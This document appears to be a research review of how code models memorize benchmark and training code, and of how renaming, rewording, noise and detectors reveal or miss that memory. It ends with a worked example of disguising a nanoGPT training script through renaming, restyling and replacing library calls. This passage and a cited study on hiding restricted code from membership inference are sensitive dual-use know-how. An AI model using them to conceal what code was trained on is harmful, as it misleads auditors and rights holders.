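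These are the results in points, graded by behaviour, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop on unseen tasks (cost of new names) | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |
| Extra drop on seen tasks (difference in differences) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |
| Total drop on seen tasks | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Gain from training, on originals | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
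| Gain from training, on variants | 4.2 (1.1 to 7.8) | 4.4 |

Renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had not trained on and by 8.2 points on tasks it had. About 60% of the drop on the trained tasks therefore did not depend on memory of those tasks.

Someone who tested only the copy of Qwen that had seen the tasks would find an 8.2-point drop and might attribute all of it to memorization. The drop is close to the 7.6 points that Qwen gained from training, but only because two errors nearly cancel. It includes 4.9 points that come from the new names and are unrelated to having seen the tasks, and it leaves out 4.2 points of the training gain that remain after renaming.

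The errors don't cancel for Gemma, whose 4.9-point drop on seen tasks is well below the 8.0 points it gained from training. Most of the drop, 3.6 points, came from exposure, the reverse of Qwen's result. A correction for the drop caused by new names, measured on one model, therefore can't simply be applied to another.

### How firm the split is

The intervals for the difference in differences include zero for both models, so the experiment doesn't establish that renaming removed any of the gain in correctness. With the same variation between tasks, the team would need about 240 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.3 points. They had 90, and TLA+-Bench has only 146 system specifications. They also trained each copy only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

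Grading by name gives clearer differences in differences, of 3.5 points for Qwen (0.4 to 6.9) and 5.8 for Gemma (1.5 to 10.5). One likely reason is that a copy trained on a task could learn the names that the configuration file requires, and renaming makes that knowledge useless. This is memory, but it affects the score only because the grader checks names.

"Unseen" tasks are only those a copy had not seen in this extra training. The specifications come from public repositories, so Qwen and Gemma may have been trained on them originally. If so, part of the drop on unseen tasks could reflect memorization from that earlier training, and the 4.9 points would overstate the effect of new names. Both copies also trained on 292 specifications with ordinary names, which might have made random names more unfamiliar to them.

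In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Scores rose 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 points on the other, so comparing the two halves would miss most of the benefit of training.

Bisharat and colleagues also checked whether the length limit on answers had caused the drop after renaming. Random names break into more tokens, so answers to the renamed variants were slightly more likely to be cut off. But on the 43 tasks where no answer was cut off, the drop on unseen tasks was larger, at 9.8 points (3.7 to 16.3). These tasks had shorter specifications, so the models may have solved more of them before renaming, which left more room for a drop.

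Real contamination rarely includes a specification together with the exact description used in the test, so the team trained another pair of Qwen copies on the raw specification files alone. Training raised scores on the originals by only 2.7 points (−0.2 to 5.8). Renaming lowered scores by 0.4 points on unseen tasks and by a further 2.7 on seen ones, and both intervals include zero. This experiment is the closest to ordinary contamination, but it provides little evidence about correctness.

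### What likelihood adds

Pass rates are noisy when a model fails most tasks, but likelihood can be measured for every token, even if the model never writes a working specification. The team measured the average log-probability each copy assigned to the tokens of the reference specification, given its description.

Training Qwen on a task raised the average log-probability per token by 0.34 on the original text, which makes each token about 40% more probable on average. On the renamed version, the gain was 0.18, or about 20%. The gain was larger on the original for all 110 tasks tested, by an average of 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19). Gemma gained 0.33 on the originals, and its gain was 0.15 smaller on the renamed versions (0.12 to 0.18). Renaming removed about half of the gain in both models.

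Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a copy can't have learned random names that were never in its training data. But the gain also shrank on keywords, operators and other text that renaming leaves alone. For Qwen, the gain on this text fell by 0.07 from 0.31, a bit less than a quarter. This supports the idea that changing the names weakens a model's memory of the surrounding text, but it also shows that most of that memory survives.

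Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, rewriting the training data and testing on the originals. To find out whether a developer could hide the use of restricted code this way, they trained eight code models on Java files, either as written or after one of 23 rewrites. They then used likelihood to try to tell whether an original file had been in the training set. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a file from the training set looks more familiar to the model than one from outside it, so 50% is guessing.

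Randomly renaming variables had the largest effect in most of the models. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's AUC fell the most, from 95.4% to 85.2%, while the two 7-billion-parameter models lost only about a point. Applying all the rewrites together did not hide the originals any better. Since Yang and colleagues knew what each model had trained on, the result is good evidence that a model can learn enough from renamed code to recognize the original.

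### Comparing a program with its own variants

Likelihood can also flag individual items. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, proposed a detector in June 2026 that compares each program with ten variants of itself. A language model writes the variants by renaming functions and variables and replacing the test cases in the problem statement. The detector then calculates each version's perplexity, where *T* is the number of tokens:

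PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log P(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model gave the next token a probability of one half. The detector flags the original *x*₀ if its perplexity is lower than that of every variant:

PPL(*x*₀) < min( PPL(*x*₁), …, PPL(*x*₁₀) )

In one example, the detector flagged a function for scheduling cargo shipments because its perplexity was 1.71, while its variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76. The method's main attraction is that no one has to choose a cut-off.

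For models that don't reveal their probabilities, Li and colleagues used another version of the detector. The model completes each program from its beginning, and the detector counts how many seven-token sequences in the completion also appear in the real ending. It flags the original program if its overlap is higher than that of every variant.

They tested both versions on the APPS programming exercises with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model further on half of the selected problems, mixed with ordinary web text, and held out the other half. The table gives macro F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were in the training data with the share of training items that the detector flagged, and macro F1 averages this with the equivalent score for unseen items. Guessing at random gives about 50, and giving every item the same answer gives about 33.

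| Passes through the training half | Qwen, perplexity | Llama, perplexity | Qwen, outputs only | Llama, outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 78.5 |

The detector worked fairly well after a single pass when it had access to probabilities. Without them, it did no better than chance after one pass and needed several repetitions to improve. A benchmark item may not appear that often in a real training set.

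The detector easily beat the older methods in the comparison, but one of these was a plain perplexity cut-off that was badly placed and so easy to beat. It scored below 35, which means it gave nearly every item the same answer. After one pass, the cut-off for Qwen was a perplexity of about 22, while the cargo program had a perplexity of about 2.

### Are ordinary names more expected anyway?

The rule assumes that a model with no memory of a program would assign the original no higher probability than its variants. With ten variants, if all eleven versions were equally likely to rank first, the original would be the most probable one time in eleven, about 9%. But programmers usually choose obvious names, and a model trained on a lot of code may assign those names higher probability.

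An older study suggests that language models can assign higher probability to the original form of code even in projects they weren't trained on. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, trained simple language models on popular Java projects and tested them on different projects, where they rewrote expressions without changing their meaning. The main model gave the original order of an addition or multiplication about 1.7 times the probability of the swapped order. Shuffling variable names within a function also made the affected code less probable, by a factor of about 1.7 when names moved between variables of the same type and about 3 when they moved between types.

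The models had not trained on these projects, so memory of the particular programs can't explain the preference, though some copied code may have remained. The experiment doesn't show how large the preference is in SrDetection, because shuffling puts names in the wrong places, whereas a language model that writes variants chooses sensible substitutes, some of which may be more predictable than the originals.

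Li and colleagues' selection of test problems hides this issue. Before the extra training, they removed every problem whose original already had the lowest perplexity. They wanted to exclude problems that the models might have seen, but this step also removed unseen problems with naturally expected names. The detector would therefore have flagged none of the remaining problems before the training, so its false-alarm rate started at zero. Nobody can apply this filter to an ordinary benchmark, because it would remove exactly the items that the detector flags.

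The filter removed many problems, leaving 2,112 for Qwen and 4,412 for Llama. If both models started from the same problems, at least 2,300 of those that passed the filter for Llama failed it for Qwen. Qwen may have trained on many of them, or it may just have a stronger preference for ordinary names, and the detector can't distinguish these explanations.

The scores therefore show that extra training changes which version a model finds most expected, but not how often the detector is right about a public model. In tests on 15 public models, the detector flagged more than 90% of BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many libraries, for most models, and 58% for StarCoder2 3B. StarCoder2 came out in February 2024 and BigCodeBench in June 2024, so the model can't have trained on the published benchmark, although its training data might have included some of the code behind it. A natural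 preference for the original text more likely explains much of that 58%. On MBPP, the detector flagged between 1% and 15% of the problems for most models, roughly what it would flag by chance.

Li and colleagues could measure the preference by running the detector on newly written programs that a model can't have seen. If it flagged 40% of them, a 45% rate on a benchmark would be weak evidence of contamination.

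### Functions that no model had seen

Asjad did write new programs for *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (September 2026), which studies a different task. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like source code, but the compiled file no longer contains the programmer's names. The decompiler Ghidra therefore uses placeholders such as `iVar1` and `param_2`, which language models are good at replacing with descriptive names. A model might work these names out from the code, or it might recognize a familiar function and recall the names that usually go with it.

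After committing to an analysis plan, Asjad wrote 20 new functions to rule out recall of a particular function. The functions stayed unpublished during the study, and a record of their digital fingerprints shows that they existed before the experiment ran. A second set contained 25 textbook functions, such as one that counts vowels. The main model was Claude Sonnet 5.

The experiment changed the placeholders in two ways. This loop, which adds up a list, illustrates them.

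```c
local_10 = 0;
for (iVar1 = 0; iVar1 < param_2; iVar1 = iVar1 + 1) {
    local_10 = local_10 + param_1[iVar1];
}
```

Consistent renaming here swaps the placeholder names with one another. In Ghidra's output, the prefix `iVar` marks an integer and `param_` marks an argument. After the swap, the loop below still sums a list, but the prefixes no longer correctly indicate what each value is.

```c
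param_1 = 0;
for (local_10 = 0; local_10 < iVar1; local_10 = local_10 + 1) {
    param_1 = param_1 + param_2[local_10];
}
```

Scrambling replaces each occurrence of a name separately. This breaks the program, because the loop no longer tests the same variable that it increments.

```c
iVar1 = 0;
for (param_2 = 0; local_10 < param_2; param_1 = iVar1 + 1) {
    local_10 = param_2 + local_10[param_1];
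}
```

Scrambling thus doesn't preserve the code's semantics, but it is a useful control because any skill that remains after it can't depend on following values through the code by name.

To measure how much each change removed, Asjad took every pair of places that referred to the same value and counted how many pairs still shared a name. Consistent renaming kept all of them. Scrambling kept 28%, about what chance would give. A milder version that swapped names only within the same prefix kept 78%, because the functions were so short that many prefixes had just one name. The check was important because the first run had used consistent renaming by mistake, and a full draft had already reported that run as an experiment on broken links between values.

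### Why the names came back anyway

A program scored how close the model's names were in meaning to the programmer's. Unrelated names don't score zero on this measure, so the baseline was the score of the model's names against those of the wrong functions. On the new functions, the model scored 0.309 against a baseline of 0.237, an advantage of 0.072. On the textbook functions, the advantage was 0.110. Synonyms that a reader would accept scored about 0.43.

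Scrambling the input made almost no difference. On all 20 new functions, the score with untouched input minus the score with scrambled input was −0.001 (−0.034 to 0.030), though the abstract gives +0.001 with a slightly narrower interval. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the same input, the difference was 0.008 (−0.030 to 0.042). Neither model showed a detectable effect on the textbook functions either.

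For the vowel counter, Claude named the four variables `str_ptr`, `vowelCount`, `index` and `currentChar` when given the normal input. It named them `str`, `vowel_count`, `index` and `current_char` when given the scrambled input.

The model produces the expected names even when the program makes no sense. On the textbook functions this could look like memory, but it also happened on functions that the model could not have memorized. The model may be guessing from habit, for instance by calling a loop counter `index`, or it may be reading the operations, which scrambling leaves in place. Code that steps through a string until it reaches a zero byte, comparing each character with vowels, is probably counting vowels, whatever the variables are called. Asjad acknowledges that separating these explanations would take another experiment that changes the operations and keeps the names.

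The study is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Asjad claims only that the experiment would have detected contributions above 0.056, and the model's total advantage on new functions was 0.072. So up to three-quarters of that advantage could have depended on the names and the links between them without the experiment reliably detecting it.

A small sample had already produced a misleading result in this study. Ghidra's type prefixes appeared to raise the score by 0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 textbook functions, but the effect was −0.005 with all 25. Rerunning the experiment with identical inputs also changed the smallest effect it could detect from 0.039 to 0.056, but did not change its conclusions.

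The model improved the names about twice as much on textbook functions as on new ones, which is consistent with memory playing some role. However, the planned tests were inconclusive (p-values of about 0.08). The one person who wrote the new functions also knew the hypothesis and might have unintentionally made their names harder to guess.

### What each design can identify

| Design | What the researchers knew | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
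|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies trained on different halves (Bisharat and colleagues) | Which tasks each copy saw in the extra training | How much of a drop comes from that training and how much also occurs without it | Memory from the model's original training |
| A program against its own variants (Li and colleagues) | Which items were in the extra training, but not what public models had seen | Whether training makes the original text more expected than its variants | Memory as opposed to a natural preference for the original names |
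| New functions with scrambled names (Asjad) | That the functions were unpublished | Whether success depends on names and the links between them | Whether a model that still succeeds is guessing from habit or reading the operations |

A stronger experiment would combine the first and last of these designs. Researchers would write several hundred new tasks, train one copy of a model on each half, and test both copies on the originals and the variants, with a grader that ignores names. Neither copy would have any memory of the half it wasn't trained on, so the drop in its score on those tasks would measure the effect of new names alone. The result would apply only to that model, at the number of repetitions the researchers chose. For a commercial model with unknown training data, they could use the new tasks to estimate the effect of new names, but they would have to assume that new names would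 lower the model's score on the benchmark's tasks by the same amount if it had never seen them.

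## Can a model still recall a program after it has been rewritten?

The rewriting probe misses memorization when the model can still recall the program after the rewrite. In the two-copy experiment by Bisharat and colleagues, renaming every identifier removed only about half of the increase in the models' log-probabilities from training.

### Rewording a problem the model has memorized

Researchers reported in 2023 that training a model on rephrased test items inflates its test score. *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper in which Zhang and colleagues changed the answers to benchmark tasks, shows how completely such memory can survive rewording. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on programming problems and their solutions, then tested it on four versions of the same problems.

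| Version of the problem | Score before training | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 94% | 32 |
| Description paraphrased | 63% | 93% | 30 |
| Description scrambled | 47% | 84% | 37 |
| Required answer changed | about 43% | about 43% | about 0 |

Training added 32 points on the originals, and 30 of them carried over to the paraphrases. Someone who tested only the trained model would see a one-point drop on the paraphrases, miss this gain, and might conclude that the model had memorized almost nothing.

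Scrambling the problem descriptions is even more misleading. It lowered the score by 15 points before contamination and by 10 afterward, so contamination made the model look more robust. This is probably because a model that has memorized a problem needs only a few recognizable words, while other models need most of the description.

The model had nearly memorized the set, and these rewrites changed an English description, not a program. A problem that appeared once in a large web crawl used for training would probably be memorized less strongly, so rewording might disrupt recall more easily.

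### Changing the answer instead of the wording

When a problem is only reworded, the memorized solution is still correct, so a model gets the same score whether it recalls the answer or works it out. Changing the required answer shows which one the model did, because the memorized solution is now wrong.

Suppose a model recalls the published solution for half of the tasks and has a 60% chance of solving each of the others. It scores 80% on the originals and, if its memory survives rewording, 80% on the reworded tasks. On tasks with changed answers it scores 30%, because every recalled solution fails. A model with the same skill and no memory would score 60% on all three sets of tasks.

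In the latest version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to make the changed tasks. It altered one piece of logic in the reference solution and then edited the description to match. For example, one original task asks for a number in binary, so that 8 becomes `1000`, and the changed task asks for the digits in reverse order, giving `0001`.

```python
def decimal_to_binary(n):
    return bin(n).replace("0b", "")

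def decimal_to_binary_rev(n):
    return bin(n)[2:][::-1]
```

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved the first task and failed the second, although reversing a string is hardly difficult for a model of that size.

In the 2025 run, the model's answers to the changed problems also came to resemble the old solutions. Their average similarity rose from 0.157 to 0.612 during training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity alone proves little here, because a correct answer to the changed problem differs from the old solution in only one piece of logic. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by the relative fall in accuracy to get what they call the Harmful Memorization Index:

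HMI = similarity to the old solution × (1 − accuracy on changed tasks / accuracy on originals)

Llama 3.1 8B's answers to changed tasks from BigCodeBench had an average similarity of 0.21 to the old solutions, and its accuracy fell by 44% of its original value. The index multiplies these two numbers, which gives about 0.09. Because both are averages, the similar answers and the failures may come from different tasks. A second version of the index scores each task separately, but it includes only tasks that the model solved in their original form, which brings back the regression to the mean that affected the Java repair results.

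### The price of a new task

A changed task may be harder than the original, so a lower score on it does not necessarily mean the model memorized the original. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B already scored 19 points lower on the changed problems than on the originals. It might have memorized some of the originals earlier, or the changed problems might have been harder. The gap grew to 51 points after training, which is better evidence of memorization because both sets of problems stayed the same.

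Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's wording caused the fall in accuracy by having it reword the original descriptions without changing the tasks. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell by 0% of its original value after rewording, compared with 12% on the changed tasks. On BigCodeBench, it fell by 5% after rewording and 46% on the changed tasks. Awkward wording therefore explains little of the fall, but this test can't show whether the changed tasks are harder.

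The four programmers who compared the tasks judged about as many of the changed tasks to be easier than the originals as harder. But the most common version of a problem may be easier for a model. For example, many more programs convert numbers to binary than to reversed binary, and a model can learn the usual pattern from them without memorizing any one program.

The tests may also have become stricter. For MBPP+, the researchers kept the official test inputs and recalculated the expected outputs, but for BigCodeBench they had to write new tests. Qwen2.5 32B scored slightly higher on the changed MBPP+ tasks than on the originals (77% against 75%), while its score on BigCodeBench fell from 44% to 27%. The difference could reflect the harder benchmark, the new tests or both.

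A model can also produce answers that resemble the old solutions to tasks it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested it on the rest. Its index on these held-out tasks rose from 0.07 to 0.18, and the similarity of its answers to the old solutions rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The training can't have taught it those solutions, so it probably learned the benchmark's general style and conventions. The researchers therefore do not treat a high index as proof that a model trained on a task.

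### The same logic in new text

A model can also do the rewriting itself, reproducing a program's logic in different code. Meeus and colleagues at Meta measured how often this happens with four open models (two sizes of OLMo 3, plus StarCoder and CrystalCoder). Each of these target models had trained on a known collection of code, and its reference model was an earlier version of itself.

The researchers selected functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained specific logic, such as business rules with fixed values. They gave both models a function's first line and some of the code before it, without describing what the function should do, and had them write the rest.

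To compare behaviour, they had Claude Code, a coding agent, build an environment to run each function and write ten inputs for it. The inputs had to exercise at least 80% of the original function's lines. The agent then ran the original function and both models' versions on each input, comparing return values, errors, printed text, changes to objects and files written. Setting up and running these tests took two minutes per Python function and five per Rust function. About one in ten functions gave no usable result.

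A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The target model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- The two texts had little overlap, with a BLEU score below 0.75. (BLEU measures shared short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.)
- The reference model's version did not behave like the original.

One function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a completely restructured version that matched the original's output on 80% of the inputs, while its reference model's version matched on none. The BLEU score was 0.26, so a search for copied text would have found nothing.

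Across models and languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The rate was 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo 3 32B, 0.7% to 2.8% for its 7-billion-parameter version, and at most 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 32B reproduced but its reference model did not. About two-thirds of the functions that text comparison flagged for OLMo 3 32B behaved differently from the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments.

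Some of the matches may come from better coding skill instead of memory. The target models had trained on much more than the selected functions, and that training could have helped them predict what a function should do. Withholding descriptions and choosing functions with unusual logic reduce this problem but don't remove it. However, OLMo's reference models had already trained on some of the code at an earlier stage, which would hide some memorization.

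The experiment also tests a different part of recall from the rewriting probe, because the models received the original opening lines and produced new text for the rest. It shows that a model can store logic without tying it to one wording, but it doesn't show that a renamed opening would still trigger the memory. The trained Qwen model did recognize reworded problems, but these were descriptions instead of code.

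A program may be especially hard to disguise by rewriting when the training data already contains many versions of it. The Python functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 32B reproduced in different text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. But this comparison did not exclude functions that the reference model could also write, so part of the difference may arise because common logic is easy to produce without any memory of a particular program.

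Running every function is slow, so the researchers also tried having a language model judge whether two functions did the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the real matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. Only about 2% of the functions in this test were real matches, so even a 1% error rate would make many of the flags wrong. Among 5,000 functions, the judge would find about 67 of 98 real matches and wrongly flag about 49 others.

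### Problems garbled past reading

A rewrite can also remove the information that a model would need to work out the answer. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, gave five models LeetCode problems with typing errors added, words deleted or the end cut off. They used ten levels of noise, up to 1.0. Four researchers with strong coding skills looked at examples and thought they could solve none of the problems above 0.5.

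The models could solve some problems. The researchers compared the site's first 20 problems, which were about ten years old, with 20 from March 2025, after every model in the test had been released.

| Measure | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without noise | about 61% | about 33% |
| Share of that score lost at noise level 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
| Noise level at which half the score was gone | 0.70 | 0.29 |
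| Successes above noise level 0.7 | 122 of 900 | 0 of 900 |

In the most striking case, a problem was cut off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models solved it by writing a function that reverses the digits of an integer, although the remaining text doesn't mention reversal.

Heavy noise destroys the information a model needs to solve a problem, so a score that stays above zero suggests memorization, whereas in the usual probe the sign is a drop in score. A test with heavy noise can detect memorization that is strong enough to survive rewording, which an ordinary rewrite would miss.

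The new problems were also harder for the models before any noise was added, but this can't explain the contrast. If the models had kept the same share of their original score on both sets, they would have solved the new problems about 65 times above a noise level of 0.7, but they never solved one. The sample is still small, because the 900 attempts repeat only 20 problems across different models and kinds of noise. The first problems on LeetCode are also among its best known, so models have probably memorized most published tasks less well.

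Sendyka and colleagues also tested whether the models were just good at correcting errors. They took a famous problem, finding the median of two sorted arrays, and wrote a similar one that asked which array was longer. All five models solved the new problem in clean text. After the researchers garbled it, three answered the famous problem instead and two wrote unrelated programs. All five also gave the famous solution to another clean problem, which asked for two separate medians, but it was worded so clumsily that a person might have misread it too.

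### Restoring the original names

A model might also recover from a renaming by inferring the original names. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *More Context, Mixed Results* on 51 Java projects published between August 2025 and June 2026. They used three obfuscators, programs that make code hard to read, to replace the projects' own class, method and field names with short, meaningless ones such as `a` and `b`. The names of outside libraries stayed readable.

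Each model first had to identify which names in a method had been replaced. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this well from the method alone, with F1 scores of 81% to 86%. Its best score rose to 91.6% when it could look up one or two names elsewhere in the project. However, names like `a` and `b` are fairly easy to spot, and sensible synonyms would be much harder to detect.

Restoring the original names was much harder. The table shows how often the models restored the exact name when told which ones to replace.

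| Code the model could see | Qwen3 30B | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 5.7% | 4.6% | 9.9% |
| Also an outline of its class | 7.5% | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| The whole class | 8.4% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| Also the methods that call it or that it calls | 8.4% | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Field names were the easiest, and DeepSeek restored 32.9% of them when it received relevant code from the rest of the project.

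Exact match is a strict standard for recovered names. In one example, Qwen recovered three of five names exactly and proposed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, which would serve a reader just as well. But approximate names may not always bring back a memorized solution. CodeCocoon's synonyms, combined with small structural changes, stopped Claude 3.7 from producing its fix for Lang-43.

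These figures mostly describe what models can infer without memory, because Queyrut and colleagues chose recent projects to prevent recall. All 51 projects appeared after Qwen's release and OLMo's training cutoff. The team also searched OLMo's public training data and removed about 200 methods per obfuscator that had distinctive matches. DeepSeek's model came out in July 2026, after the last of the projects, and the company has not published the model's training cutoff. Its higher scores could therefore reflect some recall as well as greater skill. A model restoring the names in a famous library could score higher than any of these figures, since it might remember the names.

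### Wrong names that stay

Renaming can also replace good names with plausible but false ones. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted such names in two JavaScript programs, a physics simulation and a pathfinding algorithm, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make the code readable again. In the physics program, for instance, the force that pushes points apart was called `attraction`.

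When the rest of the code was readable, Opus corrected the false names by following the arithmetic. After an obfuscator scrambled the control flow and encoded the text strings, Opus kept the false names in all 13 baseline runs. It also kept them in all 12 runs that tested different prompts, including those that explicitly told it to check each name against the mathematics.

Opus had often understood the code anyway. In 15 of the 17 physics runs that Guzmán Lorenzo examined for this, the model wrote a false name in the code and a correct description beside it, such as a comment about repulsion next to the variable `attraction`. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead of a deobfuscated one, false names remained in one of five physics runs and none of five pathfinding runs. This may be because Opus treated deobfuscation as a kind of translation, with the decoded names as part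 of the source text.

The names a model writes are therefore unreliable evidence of what it recognizes. Someone comparing Opus's output with the original program could take `attraction` as a sign that the disguise had worked, even though the comment correctly identified what the code did. The evidence is limited to two programs and almost entirely to one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo scored the comments without a second scorer, knowing which names were false.

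Agents can also undo structural rewrites, and some did so by restoring a repository from its version history. However, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* that an agent searching for security flaws regained 25.9 points of success when told which fixed rewrite had altered the code, but only 3.5 points when the rewrite followed a pattern taken from real projects' commits.

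## What would still identify machine-learning training code after a rewrite?

Code that trains a machine-learning model may be harder to disguise than the short functions and bug fixes used in most existing experiments. Much of a training program consists of settings, a dataset and a few well-known library calls, so there are few names to change, and many of the numbers must stay the same. A short script can illustrate which clues to its origin remain after each kind of rewrite. The clues below come from reasoning about this one example, not from measuring what a model would recognize.

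### A small training script

The script trains a small GPT-style language model to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. It is a simplified version of an example in nanoGPT, a popular repository by Andrej Karpathy, and most of its settings match those in the repository's configuration file, *train_shakespeare_char.py*.

```python
import math, numpy as np, torch
from torch import nn
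from torch.nn import functional as F

vocab_size, block_size, n_layer, n_head, n_embd = 65, 256, 6, 6, 384

class Block(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.ln_1, self.ln_2 = nn.LayerNorm(n_embd), nn.LayerNorm(n_embd)
        self.c_attn, self.c_proj = nn.Linear(n_embd, 3 * n_embd), nn.Linear(n_embd, n_embd)
        self.mlp = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(n_embd, 4 * n_embd), nn.GELU(),
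                                 nn.Linear(4 * n_embd, n_embd), nn.Dropout(0.2))
    def forward(self, x):
        q, k, v = self.c_attn(self.ln_1(x)).unflatten(2, (3, n_head, -1)).permute(2, 0, 3, 1, 4)
        y = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, v, is_causal=True)
        x = x + self.c_proj(y.transpose(1, 2).flatten(2))
        return x + self.mlp(self.ln_2(x))

class GPT(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
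        super().__init__()
        self.wte, self.wpe = nn.Embedding(vocab_size, n_embd), nn.Embedding(block_size, n_embd)
        self.h = nn.Sequential(*[Block() for _ in range(n_layer)])
        self.ln_f, self.lm_head = nn.LayerNorm(n_embd), nn.Linear(n_embd, vocab_size)
    def forward(self, idx):
        return self.lm_head(self.ln_f(self.h(self.wte(idx) + self.wpe.weight)))

torch.manual_seed(1337)
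data = np.fromfile("data/shakespeare_char/train.bin", dtype=np.uint16)
data = torch.from_numpy(data.astype(np.int64))
model = GPT()
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters(), betas=(0.9, 0.99))
for it in range(5000):
    cosine = 0.5 * (1 + math.cos(math.pi * (it - 100) / 4900))
    optimizer.param_groups[0]["lr"] = 1e-3 * it / 100 if it < 100 else 1e-4 + 9e-4 * cosine
    ix = torch.randint(len(data) - block_size, (64,))
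    x, y = (torch.stack([data[i + s : i + s + block_size] for i in ix]) for s in (0, 1))
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x).flatten(0, 1), y.flatten())
    optimizer.zero_grad(); loss.backward(); optimizer.step()
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "out-shakespeare-char/ckpt.pt")
```

The model represents each character as 384 numbers, passes them through six blocks and produces a score for each of the 65 characters that could come next. The training loop picks 64 passages at random and computes the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next character a low probability. The AdamW optimizer then adjusts the model's weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises for 100 steps and then falls along a cosine curve.

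Almost every line points to nanoGPT. The names `n_embd`, `block_size`, `ln_1` and `c_proj` all appear in *nanogpt / model.py*, a copy of the repository's model file. The file paths contain the dataset's name. The repository also contains a data-preparation program, a README and a commit history.

### Renaming, reordering and restyling

Consistent renaming removes the most obvious clues. For example, the start of the `Block` class could become:

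```python
class Stage(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.na, self.nb = nn.LayerNorm(width), nn.LayerNorm(width)
        self.mix, self.out = nn.Linear(width, 3 * width), nn.Linear(width, width)
```

The PyTorch calls keep their names, because the library defines them. The layer sizes, vocabulary size, optimizer settings, learning-rate schedule and loss formula also stay the same, as does everything outside the script. The dataset's name stays too, because it is part of a file path and changing it would mean renaming the folder as well.

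Reordering statements adds very little to the disguise, because every clue that survived renaming would survive reordering too. The script could, for example, create the output layer before the blocks, or set the learning rate after picking the passages.

Control-flow changes can hide some of the numbers. The learning-rate schedule could become:

```python
step = 0
while step < 5000:
    if step >= 100:
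        rate = 1e-4 + 4.5e-4 * (1 + math.cos(math.pi * (step - 100) / 4900))
    else:
        rate = 1e-5 * step
```

The peak learning rate of 0.001 no longer appears in the source code, but the schedule is the same, and printing `rate` at each step would reveal the peak. The calls, sizes, other settings and data all remain.

Restyling goes further and rewrites the code as another programmer might, for example by storing the weights in a dictionary instead of in classes, writing `width = 64 * heads` instead of 384, and splitting the script into several files. It can also cover the surroundings, with a new README, a reformatted configuration file and a single-commit history. It should also remove the comments, since nanoGPT's configuration file labels its settings "baby GPT model :)". But the character table still has 65 rows and 384 columns when the program runs, so an agent that prints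 the shapes of the weights will see the original sizes. The library calls and the loss formula also remain.

### Replacing the library calls

Hand-written code can replace the PyTorch calls. This function does the work of `F.cross_entropy`:

```python
def penalty(scores, target):
    top = scores.max(-1, keepdim=True).values
    total = top + (scores - top).exp().sum(-1, keepdim=True).log()
    return (total - scores.gather(-1, target[..., None])).mean()
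```

The name of the loss has gone, but the formula has not. If *s*ⱼ is the model's score for character *j* and *y* is the actual next character, both versions compute

loss = log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) − *s*ᵧ

and average it over all positions. Any correct replacement has to compute this quantity, and a model that knows the formula could recognize it under any names.

Replacing the optimizer can even add clues. The script relies on PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01 for AdamW, but a hand-written version has to include that value explicitly. It also has to include the two averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.99.

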